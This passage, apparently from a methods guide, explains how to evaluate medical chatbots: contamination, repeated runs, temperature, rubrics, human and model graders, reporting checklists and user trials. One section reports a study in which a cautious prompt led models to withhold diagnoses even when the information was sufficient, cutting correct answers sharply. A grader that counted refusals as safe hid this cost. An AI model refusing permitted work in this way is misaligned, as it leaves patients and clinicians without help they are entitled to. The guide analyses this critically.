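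Dates are the other main clue to contamination. Under TRIPOD-LLM's item 5c, authors give the dates of the oldest and newest text in both the development and test data. If the researchers wrote a question after the model's training ended, it can't have been in the training data, though a nearly identical older question may have been. STARD-AI's item on how an external test set differs from the training data (29) suits developers, who know what they trained on. CHART has no item on contamination apart from one on the sources of the prompts.

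The researchers can also look for signs of contamination in the results. Suppose 20 of the 50 questions came from a public website and the researchers wrote the other 30 themselves. If MediChat gave acceptable answers to 18 of the public questions (90%) and 17 of the new ones (57%), the gap could be due to contamination or to the public questions being easier. To distinguish the two, the researchers could alter a detail in each public question so that the right answer changes, for example by replacing warfarin with a drug that is safe to take with ibuprofen. A model that has memorised the original answer may still warn about bleeding.

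Web search creates a similar problem during the test. MediChat searched the web for 22 of the 50 questions and may have found a page with the question and its answer. Search can be a fair part of the test because patients can benefit from it too, but a patient's own question will rarely be online with an answer already written for it. The researchers should check which pages MediChat cited.

Contamination also complicates CHART's requirement to publish every prompt and answer. Once the questions are online, developers may train later models on them, and a rise from 35 to 42 acceptable answers might then reflect memorization. A reasonable compromise would be for researchers to publish the 50 questions and write a second, similar set that they keep private for testing later models. They should run the private set through an API or account whose terms prohibit training on users' messages.

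### What repeated runs add

If the researchers run each question only once, they can't tell whether MediChat always fails the 15 questions it got wrong or fails some of them only some of the time. Suppose they run all 50 questions ten times and find that 29 always get an acceptable answer, nine never do, and the other 12 get one in half of the runs. The average score is still 70%, because the average number of acceptable answers per run is 29 + 6 = 35 out of 50.

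Miller splits the variance of such a score into two parts. The first comes from differences between questions, since some are easier than others. The second comes from differences between answers to the same question. If *B* is the variance between questions, *W* is the average variance within a question, *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of runs of each, then:

variance of the average score = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

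In the example, 29 questions have a true success rate of 100%, 12 have a rate of 50% and 9 have a rate of 0%. *B* is the average squared distance of these rates from their mean of 70%, which is (29 × 0.3² + 12 × 0.2² + 9 × 0.7²)/50 = 0.15. Only the 12 unstable questions vary between runs, each with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so *W* is 12 × 0.25/50 = 0.06. The standard error is the square root of the total variance.

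| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 points |

Repeating the questions reduces only the second part of the variance. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would not fall below 5.5 points, because the researchers would still have only 50 questions.

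The researchers should average the ten grades for each question and calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. A common mistake is to treat all 500 answers as independent. The simple formula then gives √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.0 points, which is right for 500 different questions but far too small for 50 questions asked ten times. The researchers should also average by question when they analyze the 250 answers from the five wordings in the previous section.

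CHART may encourage the mistake. The CHART paper, *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, says that the sample size includes the number of independent chatbot responses. An author who used a new chat for each of 500 prompts could conclude that the sample size is 500.

*evalci* warns that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In the MediChat example, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.06/50), or 4.9 points, so a 5-point gap between two models run once each could easily be noise. *evalci* cites Miller's threefold increase in the standard error as evidence about repeated answers, but Miller measured it for related questions.

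The variance within questions also helps to estimate how much of the difference between the five wordings is due to chance. Their scores ranged from 62% to 78%, with a variance of 40 (in squared percentage points). Run-to-run variation alone would produce a variance of 0.06/50, or 12 in the same units. The remaining 28 or so would come from the wording, which is a standard deviation of about 5 points. This is a rough estimate from only five wordings, but it suggests that wording affected the scores more than run-to-run variation did.

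### How many repeats are worth paying for

If the researchers have time to grade 500 answers and new questions take no effort to obtain, they should ask 500 questions once each. Miller advises repeating each question until *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*, after which more runs barely reduce the variance. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes *W* twice as large as *B*. Compared with one run, two runs then reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. In the MediChat example, the limit is only 29%.

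However, someone has to write each new question, find the right answer and draft a rubric. If a new question costs *c* times as much as running and grading one more answer, running each question about √(*cW*/*B*) times gives the most precise result for a given budget. For MediChat, *W*/*B* is 0.4, so if a question costs ten times as much as an answer, the best number of runs is √(10 × 0.4), or two.

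Repeating questions improves precision and also helps reveal rare answers. In an earlier example, a model had a one in ten chance of saying that ibuprofen with warfarin is fine. A single run would miss that answer 90% of the time, and ten runs would still miss it 35% of the time. It takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers looking for rare but dangerous answers therefore need many runs of the riskiest questions, even if two runs are enough for the rest.

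Miller describes a way to avoid repeating multiple-choice questions. If the model answers without reasoning first, researchers can use the probability it gives to the correct option as the score, which removes the variance within questions. This doesn't work when the answer is several paragraphs of advice, or when researchers use the model through a website that hides the probabilities.

### Why a temperature of zero is not a solution

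Some researchers set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely word, then run each question once. Park and colleagues quote Mukherjee and colleagues, who used this setting with the open model Vicuna, "thus removing the randomness".

That can be nearly true for a model on the researchers' own computer, but a company's servers may still give different answers to identical requests. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a language model does billions of additions for each word, and a server may group them differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting tiny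 differences can be enough to swap two almost equally likely words. Search results may also change between runs, and the company may update the model.

Even if a temperature of zero gave identical answers every time, it would change what the researchers measure. Miller considers a test with one-word, true-or-false answers. At zero, the model always gets right a question it gets right 60% of the time at the normal temperature, and always gets wrong one it gets right 40% of the time. If success rates at the normal temperature are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run was already 1/4, so the researchers gain no precision, and they can no longer reduce the variance by repeating questions.

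Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 33% and 100%, the true average is 67% at the normal temperature but 75% at zero. The effect is less predictable for longer answers, because choosing the most likely word at each step doesn't always produce the most common kind of answer.

Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. If a hospital's software runs a model at a temperature of zero, researchers should test it at zero. If patients use a website whose temperature setting is unknown, researchers who test at zero through the API are testing a different product. In either case, researchers can repeat the questions a few times to measure how much the answers vary instead of assuming that they don't.

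### Turning several answers into one result

Researchers who repeat a question have to combine the grades, and Park and colleagues show that published studies do this differently. Kim and colleagues ran each exam question three times, using the first session for their main result and the others to measure consistency. Mukherjee and colleagues took the majority vote of three runs. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate each person's cardiovascular risk five times and averaged the estimates. Suh, Shim and colleagues asked for three possible diagnoses five times and counted a case as correct if the final diagnosis was among them.

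These rules can give very different scores. The table shows the chance that a question counts as correct after three runs, given the model's chance of answering it correctly in a single run.

| Right in a single run | Majority of three | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 20% | 10% | 49% | 1% |

For MediChat, with its 29 reliable questions and 12 unstable ones, the expected score after three runs is 70% with the first answer or a majority vote, 79% if one acceptable answer is enough, and 61% if all three must be acceptable. After ten runs, the expected score would be 82% if one acceptable answer is enough and 58% if all ten must be acceptable, so a team could make MediChat look better without inventing data by choosing to report the 82%.

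Each rule fits a different use of the model:

- *The first answer, or the average of all runs*, estimates what a patient gets by asking once. The average is more precise because it uses all the data.
- *A majority vote* describes software that runs a model several times and returns the most common result. This works for categories, such as appendicitis or no appendicitis. It makes little sense for advice in free text, since a patient has no grader to tell her which of three answers is in the majority.
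- *At least one correct answer* can suit a tool that suggests diagnoses to a doctor who is able to recognise the right one. It is misleading for patients, who usually can't.
- *All answers correct* measures whether people can rely on the model every time, which is the natural standard for dangerous mistakes.

Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results. MI-CLEAR-LLM requires authors to report the rule, the reason for it, the number of attempts, and an analysis of how reliable the answers were across attempts. CHART doesn't require repeated runs, and its invented report simply states that reproducibility was not assessed.

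Kim and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of reliability that extends agreement beyond chance to more than two sets of grades. Two runs of MediChat would give the same grade on 88% of the questions. With an average score of 70%, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 42 points that the runs achieve, (88 − 58)/42, or 0.71. This equals *B*/(*B* + *W*), so a high kappa means that most of the variation comes from the questions and repeats will add little precision. A high kappa doesn't mean that the answers are good. If MediChat always got right the nine questions it always fails, its average score would rise to 88%, but its kappa would fall to 0.43.

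A report on the ten runs could include the following:

> We chose 50 questions because we could grade at most 500 answers and wanted to run each question ten times to look for unsafe advice. We drew the questions at random from messages that patients sent to two clinics in October 2026, with no more than one question per patient. The average score was 70% (approximate 95% confidence interval 59% to 81%, calculated from the 50 question averages). MediChat gave an acceptable answer in all ten runs for 29 questions, in some runs for 12 and in none for nine. Supplement 3 gives the grade for every answer.

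## Deciding what counts as a good answer and who grades it

All the calculations so far assume that 35 of MediChat's answers were acceptable and 15 were not. Someone had to assign those grades, and a different rubric or grader could have produced a different score from the same 50 answers.

### Turning an answer into a grade

A blood test result is already a number, but three paragraphs of advice have to be scored with a rubric before anyone can apply a cut-off. Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question has four criteria: the answer should warn that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, name a safer painkiller such as paracetamol, tell the woman to check with a doctor or pharmacist, and contain no false statements. Each of the other 49 questions has its own four criteria.

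| Cut-off | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| All four criteria | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| At least three | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| At least two | 43 of 50 (86%) |

All three scores describe the same answers, so the researchers should fix the cut-off before they see the results and say that they did.

Counting how many criteria an answer meets can also hide a harmful omission. An answer that names paracetamol, mentions the pharmacist and says nothing false meets three criteria without mentioning bleeding, so the woman may take the ibuprofen she already has at home. The researchers can make the bleeding warning essential, so that any answer without it fails. If five of the 35 accepted answers lacked an essential warning, the score would fall to 60%.

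A rubric can also be too narrow. If it lists only paracetamol for a sore knee, a strict grader will mark down an answer that suggests an ice pack and physiotherapy, even though that is often sound advice. Authors should say whether graders could accept good answers missing from the rubric, and how often they did.

Some chatbot answers don't commit to a recommendation. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* gives the example of cancer screening, where a chatbot may call a test "reasonable" without recommending it, list many options, or offer only a disclaimer. Authors should decide how to classify such answers, preferably in the protocol. The CHART Collaborative's invented report counts an answer without a clinical decision as incorrect, which is strict but clear to readers. If four of MediChat's 15 failures were refusals and the researchers left them out, the score would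 rise from 70% to 76% (35 of 46).

Researchers can also grade different qualities separately. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* made safety its primary outcome and scored accuracy, empathy and readability as secondary outcomes. Separate grading prevents a kind, readable tone from making up for dangerous advice. It also produces many scores, one of which will probably look good, so researchers need to name the primary outcome before they start.

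A two-by-two table is still possible for a narrower question. Suppose 20 of the 50 questions ask about drug combinations, 12 dangerous and eight harmless. If MediChat warns about nine of the dangerous combinations and two of the harmless ones, its warnings have a sensitivity of 9/12 and a specificity of 6/8, both 75%. Unlike the overall 70%, these figures show how often MediChat misses a danger and how often it raises a false alarm.

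### What the checklists require

STARD-AI's items on this subject assume that the index test and the reference standard each produce a category. Authors define the result categories of the index test (15c), describe and justify the reference standard (16a, 16b), define its categories (16c), and cross-tabulate the two sets of results (30). In a study of free text, the rubric both sets out the right answer and classifies the chatbot's answer, so there is no second set of results to cross-tabulate.

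The STARD-AI items on blinding fit no better. Under item 17b, authors report whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the index test results. MediChat's graders necessarily knew them, since they read the chatbot's text. According to *AUDIT-AI*, STARD-AI revised only four of the items it took from the 2015 checklist, and none of those four concerns cut-offs, the reference standard or blinding.

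| | STARD-AI | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a good answer | Asked for (15c, 16c) | Asked for (7c) | Asked for (7a, 7b) |
| Source of the right answer | Asked for (16a, 16b) | Partly (7a) | Asked for (7a) |
| Who graded | Partly (12) | Asked for (7d, 8c) | Asked for (7bi, 7bii) |
| Whether graders were blinded | Partly (17b) | Absent | Asked for (7biii) |
| Agreement between graders | Absent | Asked for (7d, 8b) | Absent |
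| Unclear answers | Asked for (19) | Absent | Absent, unless 7b covers it |
| Nature of the errors | Partly (23) | Partly (7a) | Asked for (10b) |
| Harmful answers | Partly (32) | Absent, unless 7a covers it | Asked for (10c) |

TRIPOD-LLM has the best items on grader agreement. Authors who follow it report the graders' qualifications, their instructions and how closely they agreed (7d). If people labelled the data, authors also provide the labelling guidelines with examples (8a) and say what share of the data more than one person labelled (8b). Item 7a, on measures of quality and types of error, applies to five of the nine tasks, including long-form question answering, but oddly not to the task that Gallifant and colleagues call "conversational agent (chatbot)". An author who classified the MediChat study under that heading alone could skip the item.

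CHART covers blinding, errors and harm better. Its main omission is agreement between graders, which appears only in the explanatory paper, as one way to check whether blinding worked.

All three checklists are much weaker when the grader is a language model.

| | Which model | Its version | Grading prompt | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Absent, unless 12 covers it | Absent | Absent | Absent |
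| TRIPOD-LLM | Partly (8c) | Partly (8c) | Partly (7d, 8a) | Partly (7b) |
| CHART | Absent | Absent | Absent, unless 7b covers it | Absent |

TRIPOD-LLM's item 8c covers the "characteristics of any models involved in labelling", which a careful author would take to include the name and version. Item 7b covers how well a measure correlates with human evaluation, but only "where applicable". Under CHART's item 7bi, authors describe the "team members" who evaluated the answers, a term most people would not apply to a program. An author could enter "1" in the box for automated evaluators in CHART's diagram without naming the model.

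### Human graders

Expertise helps graders recognise a dangerous answer, but it can also lead them to depart from the rubric. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* describes two surgeons who grade advice on an operation they perform. If the study defines a correct answer as one that matches a guideline, the surgeons may still grade answers against their own practice. Doctors may also overlook faults that matter to patients, such as an explanation that only someone with medical training could follow. For MediChat, doctors or pharmacists should judge safety, and patients could judge clarity.

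Graders have to read the answers, but they can do so without knowing where each answer came from. If the study compares MediChat with a rival, someone should remove the product names and put the answers in random order. Graders may still recognise a chatbot by its style. The CHART Collaborative suggests testing graders on answers deliberately written to be good or bad, to see whether they mark them fairly.

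At least two people should grade each answer independently, because with only one grader, readers can't tell how much the score depends on who gave it. Suppose two doctors grade MediChat's answers as follows.

| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A accepts | 31 | 4 | 35 |
| Doctor A rejects | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

The two graders agree on 41 of the 50 answers, or 82%. They would agree on about 59% by chance (0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.28). Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two graders, is therefore (82 − 59)/(100 − 59), or 0.56.

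Kappa can be low even when graders agree on most answers. Suppose two doctors grade 50 answers. Both accept 44, both reject one, and they disagree on five. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would produce 87% agreement, so kappa is only 0.23. With so few rejections, the study contains little evidence of whether the doctors can tell a bad answer from a good one. Authors should report the full table of both doctors' grades as well as kappa.

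If the grades have an order, such as "safe", "incomplete" and "dangerous", McKinney and colleagues recommend weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On this scale, a disagreement between "safe" and "incomplete" counts half as much as one between "safe" and "dangerous" with linear weights, and a quarter as much with quadratic weights. The two schemes can give quite different kappas for the same grades, so authors have to say which they used.

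The doctors' nine disagreements also need a rule. They could discuss them or ask a third person, and the final score could be anywhere from 31 to 40 acceptable answers depending on how the disagreements end. A short statement can cover all of this:

> Two general practitioners graded all 50 answers independently, without knowing which chatbot had written them. We fixed the rubric and the cut-off before running any prompts (Supplement 4). The graders agreed on 41 answers (82%, kappa 0.56). A pharmacist settled the other nine and accepted four, bringing the total to 35 acceptable answers. We counted refusals as unacceptable.

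### Model graders

Doctors' time is expensive, and a study with several models, prompt wordings and repeated runs can easily produce thousands of answers. Older automatic scores cost little but compare only the wording of the answers.

A model grader can take account of an answer's meaning. Researchers send it the question, the chatbot's answer and the rubric, sometimes with a reference answer, and ask for a grade and a reason. Researchers also use models to grade papers. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, for example, uses them to check whether trial reports follow CONSORT-AI.

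McKinney and colleagues warn that a model used as a grader can be strongly biased toward answers from models by the same developer. They recommend using a grader from a different developer, giving it clear instructions, and keeping the same grader throughout the study. They also recommend that people grade a sample of the answers, with the agreement between two people as the baseline. If two doctors reach a kappa of only 0.56, nobody should expect a model to agree with either of them much better.

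Researchers should also run the grader more than once on the same answers to see how much its grades vary by chance. But only a comparison with people's grades can reveal an error the grader makes every time, such as overlooking missing bleeding warnings.

### A safety gain that depended on the grader

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured how much the choice of model grader can matter. The experiment tested a prompt that told models to list the evidence they had and lacked, and not to give a definite diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient. Four models (xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) each answered 300 clinical questions twice, once with this prompt and once with a plain one. Many of the questions lacked details a doctor would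 need.

GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, then graded each answer on whether it was "unsafe overconfident", which roughly means giving definite advice without enough information. By its grades, the share of unsafe answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. When Afrasyab had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, grade the same answers with the same rubric, the drop was 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7.

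The two graders, GPT-5.4-nano and Sonnet, agreed on 67% of the answers they both graded, with a kappa of 0.19. GPT-5.4-nano labeled 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet labeled safe, and the reverse happened 15 times.

Doctors mostly agreed with Sonnet. In a sample of 120 answers, the majority of three doctors rated 6.7% unsafe, compared with GPT-5.4-nano's 44%. Another sample included 46 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and Sonnet had called safe, and two doctors rated all 46 safe. Human graders need checking too. A third doctor called 87.8% of the answers in the second sample unsafe, after 5.8% in the first, and gave almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90 grades. Afrasyab excluded this doctor's grades for the second sample.

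The doctors did not know which prompt had produced each answer, but they could probably guess, because the new prompt made the models use headings such as "EVIDENCE MISSING", which remained in the text.

Those headings might also have influenced the model grader, so Afrasyab tested two further prompts on the same questions. GPT-5.4-nano graded 46.7% of answers unsafe with the plain prompt and 22.9% with the cautious one. The figure was 37.7% when models used the headings without being told to hold back, and 79.8% when the prompt required the headings and told models to commit to an answer. The headings alone don't explain the cautious prompt's lower figure, so that prompt almost certainly changed how the models answered, but it is much less clear how much safer it made them.

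GPT-5.4-nano's errors also depended on which model had written the answer. It labeled more answers unsafe than Sonnet did, by 54 percentage points for Gemini and about 5 for Grok. This unevenness could change how the models rank, which equal strictness toward all of them would not. Each grader also came from the same developer as one of the four models, so neither met McKinney and colleagues' recommendation for all four.

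The choice of outcome mattered as much as the choice of grader. This rubric counts a refusal as safe even when the question contains all the information a doctor would need. On such questions, the cautious prompt reduced the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. The share fell from 75% to 17% for Gemini, but by only 2 points for GPT-5.5. These figures come from a third model grader, GPT-5.4-mini, whose grades nobody checked against doctors' grades. But the fall for Gemini is so large that a paper reporting only the safety gain would badly mislead a hospital that wanted to use the prompt.

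Afrasyab reported the study using principles from DECIDE-AI, CONSORT-AI and STARD-AI, stating that no guideline covers tests of this kind, but TRIPOD-LLM covers them under its "LLM evaluation" design. The paper still gives more information about its graders than any of these checklists requires.

### Stable rankings and unstable scores

Model graders can do better on narrower tasks. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) compared seven systems that write chest X-ray reports. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, to label whether each report described a disease as improved, unchanged or worse. They then compared the labels for the systems' reports with those for the radiologists' reports on the same scans.

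Wang and colleagues repeated the labelling five times on 400 reports, with the temperature at 0.7, and ranked the systems each time. They measured the stability of the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every run gives the same order and 0 if there is no agreement among the runs. W was 1.0 on most measures and never below 0.96.

They also had a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the radiologists' reports. The rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. This tested only part of the grading, because Qwen still labelled the seven systems' reports.

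In a more demanding comparison, clinical experts labelled a random 100 reports, and the rank correlations between their scores and Qwen's ranged from 0.85 to 1.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rankings are reliable, which seems fair for systems that are far apart in score. But on the overall measure of disease progression, the experts' scores for the best two systems, Maira2 and Libra, were 52.9 and 51.4, while Qwen's were 59.3 and 50.8. The order is the same, but Maira2's lead grew from 1.5 points to 8.5, a difference that a rank correlation doesn't show.

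The results of the two studies are compatible. Model graders can often identify the better of two systems when the gap is large, and repeated runs can confirm that the order isn't due to chance. Neither study supports assuming that a model grader's percentage is accurate. The claim that MediChat gives acceptable answers to 70% of questions therefore needs stronger evidence about the grader than a ranking does.

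### Correcting the score for grader errors

Even when answers are free text, researchers can use a two-by-two table to check the grader, treating it as a diagnostic test and a panel of doctors as the reference standard. The grader's sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects.

A grader accepts most good answers and also some bad ones, so

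observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If a model grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 accepted 70% of MediChat's answers, the true share of acceptable answers would be (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or about 71%. The correction is small because the grader wrongly rejects about 7% of all answers and wrongly accepts about 6%, so the errors nearly cancel out.

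With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the true rate is 0.30/0.55, or 55%. This grader wrongly rejects only about 3% of all answers but wrongly accepts 18%. A reader who saw only the 70% figure could not tell which of these graders produced it.

The formula also increases the uncertainty, because it divides any error in the observed rate by sensitivity + specificity − 1. The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, usually from a small sample. If *J* stands for sensitivity + specificity − 1 and *t* for the true rate, then approximately:

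variance of the true rate = [variance of the observed rate + *t*² × variance of the sensitivity + (1 − *t*)² × variance of the specificity]/*J*²

Suppose doctors check the grader on 100 other answers in each case. In the first, the grader accepts 63 of the 70 answers the doctors find acceptable and rejects 24 of the 30 they find unacceptable. In the second, it accepts 57 of the 60 acceptable answers and rejects 24 of the 40 unacceptable ones.

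| Grader | Corrected score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 70% | 57% to 83% |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80 | 71% | 51% to 92% |
| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.60 | 55% | 28% to 81% |

The intervals include the sampling error from using only 50 questions. A model grader makes little sense for a study this small, because the doctors who checked 100 answers could have graded all 50 themselves. A model grader becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of answers and the doctors can check a few hundred.

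The correction assumes that the doctors who check the grader are right, or at least closer to the truth than the grader is. It also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates in the study as in the sample the doctors checked. The best way to ensure this is to have the doctors check a random sample of the study's own answers. A grader checked on another chatbot's answers, or on easier questions, may have quite different error rates on MediChat's answers.

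Afrasyab's results show how the second assumption can fail. In a sample chosen to contain more unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano caught all six that the majority of doctors considered unsafe. Its sensitivity, here the share of unsafe answers it catches, was therefore 1.00, but its specificity was only 0.55. With these values, the formula turns the 49.3% for the plain prompt into 8%, and the 24.7% for the cautious prompt into (0.247 + 0.55 − 1)/0.55, or −37%, which is impossible.

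A grader with a specificity of 0.55 would flag 45% of the answers even if all of them were safe, but GPT-5.4-nano flagged only 24.7% of the answers to the cautious prompt. Its specificity on those answers must have been at least 0.75. The grader apparently raised fewer false alarms when models used the cautious prompt, which may explain part of the measured safety gain.

The size of that part is uncertain because the confidence interval for the specificity runs from 0.42 to 0.67. If the specificity for the plain prompt was 0.55, only 8% of its answers were unsafe, and the real gain can't have been more than 8 percentage points. If it was 0.67, 24% of the answers were unsafe, and nearly all of the measured gain could be real. Researchers who compare two prompts or two models should estimate the grader's error rates separately for each one.

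A grader like this could still save doctors' time as a first screen, because they would read only the answers it flagged, which were fewer than half of the 120 in the sample. The screen would be safe only if the grader rarely missed a dangerous answer. Six cases are too few to establish that, since the 95% interval for the grader's sensitivity extends down to 0.61.

Until the checklists cover model graders properly, authors who use one should report:

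- its name, version and settings, as for the model under test
- the full grading prompt, including the rubric and any reference answers
- whether it could tell which model or prompt had produced each answer
- how often its grades changed when it graded the same answer again
- its results against human graders as a two-by-two table, with how the researchers chose the sample

### When the reference answer is wrong

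The errors discussed so far were the grader's, but the reference answers may also contain mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and the solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, so one faulty reference answer could double its error count.

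Chandra and colleagues took unusual care over grading. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and the team thought that using a model to compare them would add another source of error. They instead gave the agents numerical values to put into the formulas, so a program could check almost every answer as a number. Even then, they found after the final runs that two prompts had left a convention open, so more than one answer was right. Their grading key accepts the conventions the agents used. A key that allowed only one could have marked right answers wrong.

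When a model is very accurate, most of its apparent errors may be errors in the reference answers. Suppose a model is right on 98% of questions and the reference answers are wrong on 4%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model will disagree with the reference answers on about 6% of questions, and it will be right in about two thirds of those cases.

Mistakes in reference answers are harder to settle in medicine than in physics, where someone can repeat the calculation. Doctors may disagree about the best treatment, and guidelines change and differ between countries. An answer that matches this year's guideline will look wrong if the rubric is based on an older one that differs. Authors following STARD-AI explain why they chose their reference standard (item 16b). For MediChat, they should also give the date and country of each guideline they used.

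Wang and colleagues examined the causes of such disagreements. When the task was to find sentences comparing a scan with an earlier one, Qwen's labels differed from those of experienced doctors in 103 of 1,975 sentences. The team judged that the model was clearly at fault in only 30. In another 58, the doctors had labelled similar phrases differently in different reports, which they could do because they, unlike the model, had read the patient's earlier report. In the remaining 15, the doctors' labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues had an interest in finding that their method worked, so an outside team might have blamed the model more often.

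Reviewing only the answers that failed biases the score upward, because nobody looks for bad answers that the grader accepted or that matched a faulty reference. Suppose the researchers review MediChat's 15 failures and find that three were acceptable, which raises the score to 38 of 50, or 76%. If they also review a random 15 of the 35 accepted answers and find that one was dangerous, about two of the 35 probably were. The best estimate is then about 36 of 50, or 72%.

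None of the three checklists has an item on changes made to the reference answers after the results are known. These changes fit best under CHART's item 10b, which covers how answers differed from the reference standard. Authors should give the score before and after the changes, list each change with its reason, and say whether the people who made the change knew which chatbot would benefit.

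## Trials in which people use the model

The 70% measures only what MediChat writes, however carefully doctors grade its 50 answers. The woman on warfarin may forget to mention that she takes it, or she may read a good answer and take the ibuprofen anyway. She might also have found the same advice on a health service's website. To learn whether access to MediChat improves people's decisions or health, researchers have to randomly assign people to use it or not and compare the two groups.

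CONSORT suits these trials much better than STARD suits evaluations that give a model a list of questions. The participants are people, the chatbot takes the place of the drug, and terms such as allocation concealment keep their usual meaning. CONSORT is harder to apply to the treatment, because a company can change the chatbot during the trial and every participant uses it differently.

### A high score that did not carry over to users

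In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, on conditions ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's.

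| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The 94.9% figure did not predict this result.

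The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant, and only slightly more of the conditions on participants' final lists were relevant (39%). The wording of messages also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

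Researchers often use exam questions or simulated patients as a cheaper substitute for a trial, but neither predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing exam questions on the same medical conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their scores on naming conditions were unrelated to real people's scores on the same scenarios.

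The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy is lost when people use the models. The models alone received the full text of each scenario, which doctors had written, and an answer counted as correct if any condition it listed matched, which favours longer lists. The participants also weren't ill. None of this affects the comparison with the control group, which had the same scenarios and scoring. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, because Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but only another trial with real users can show whether that helps.

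### Clinicians who use a model

Doctors may not gain much either. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The trial was small and the model is now old, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and also found that the combination did not always beat the model alone.

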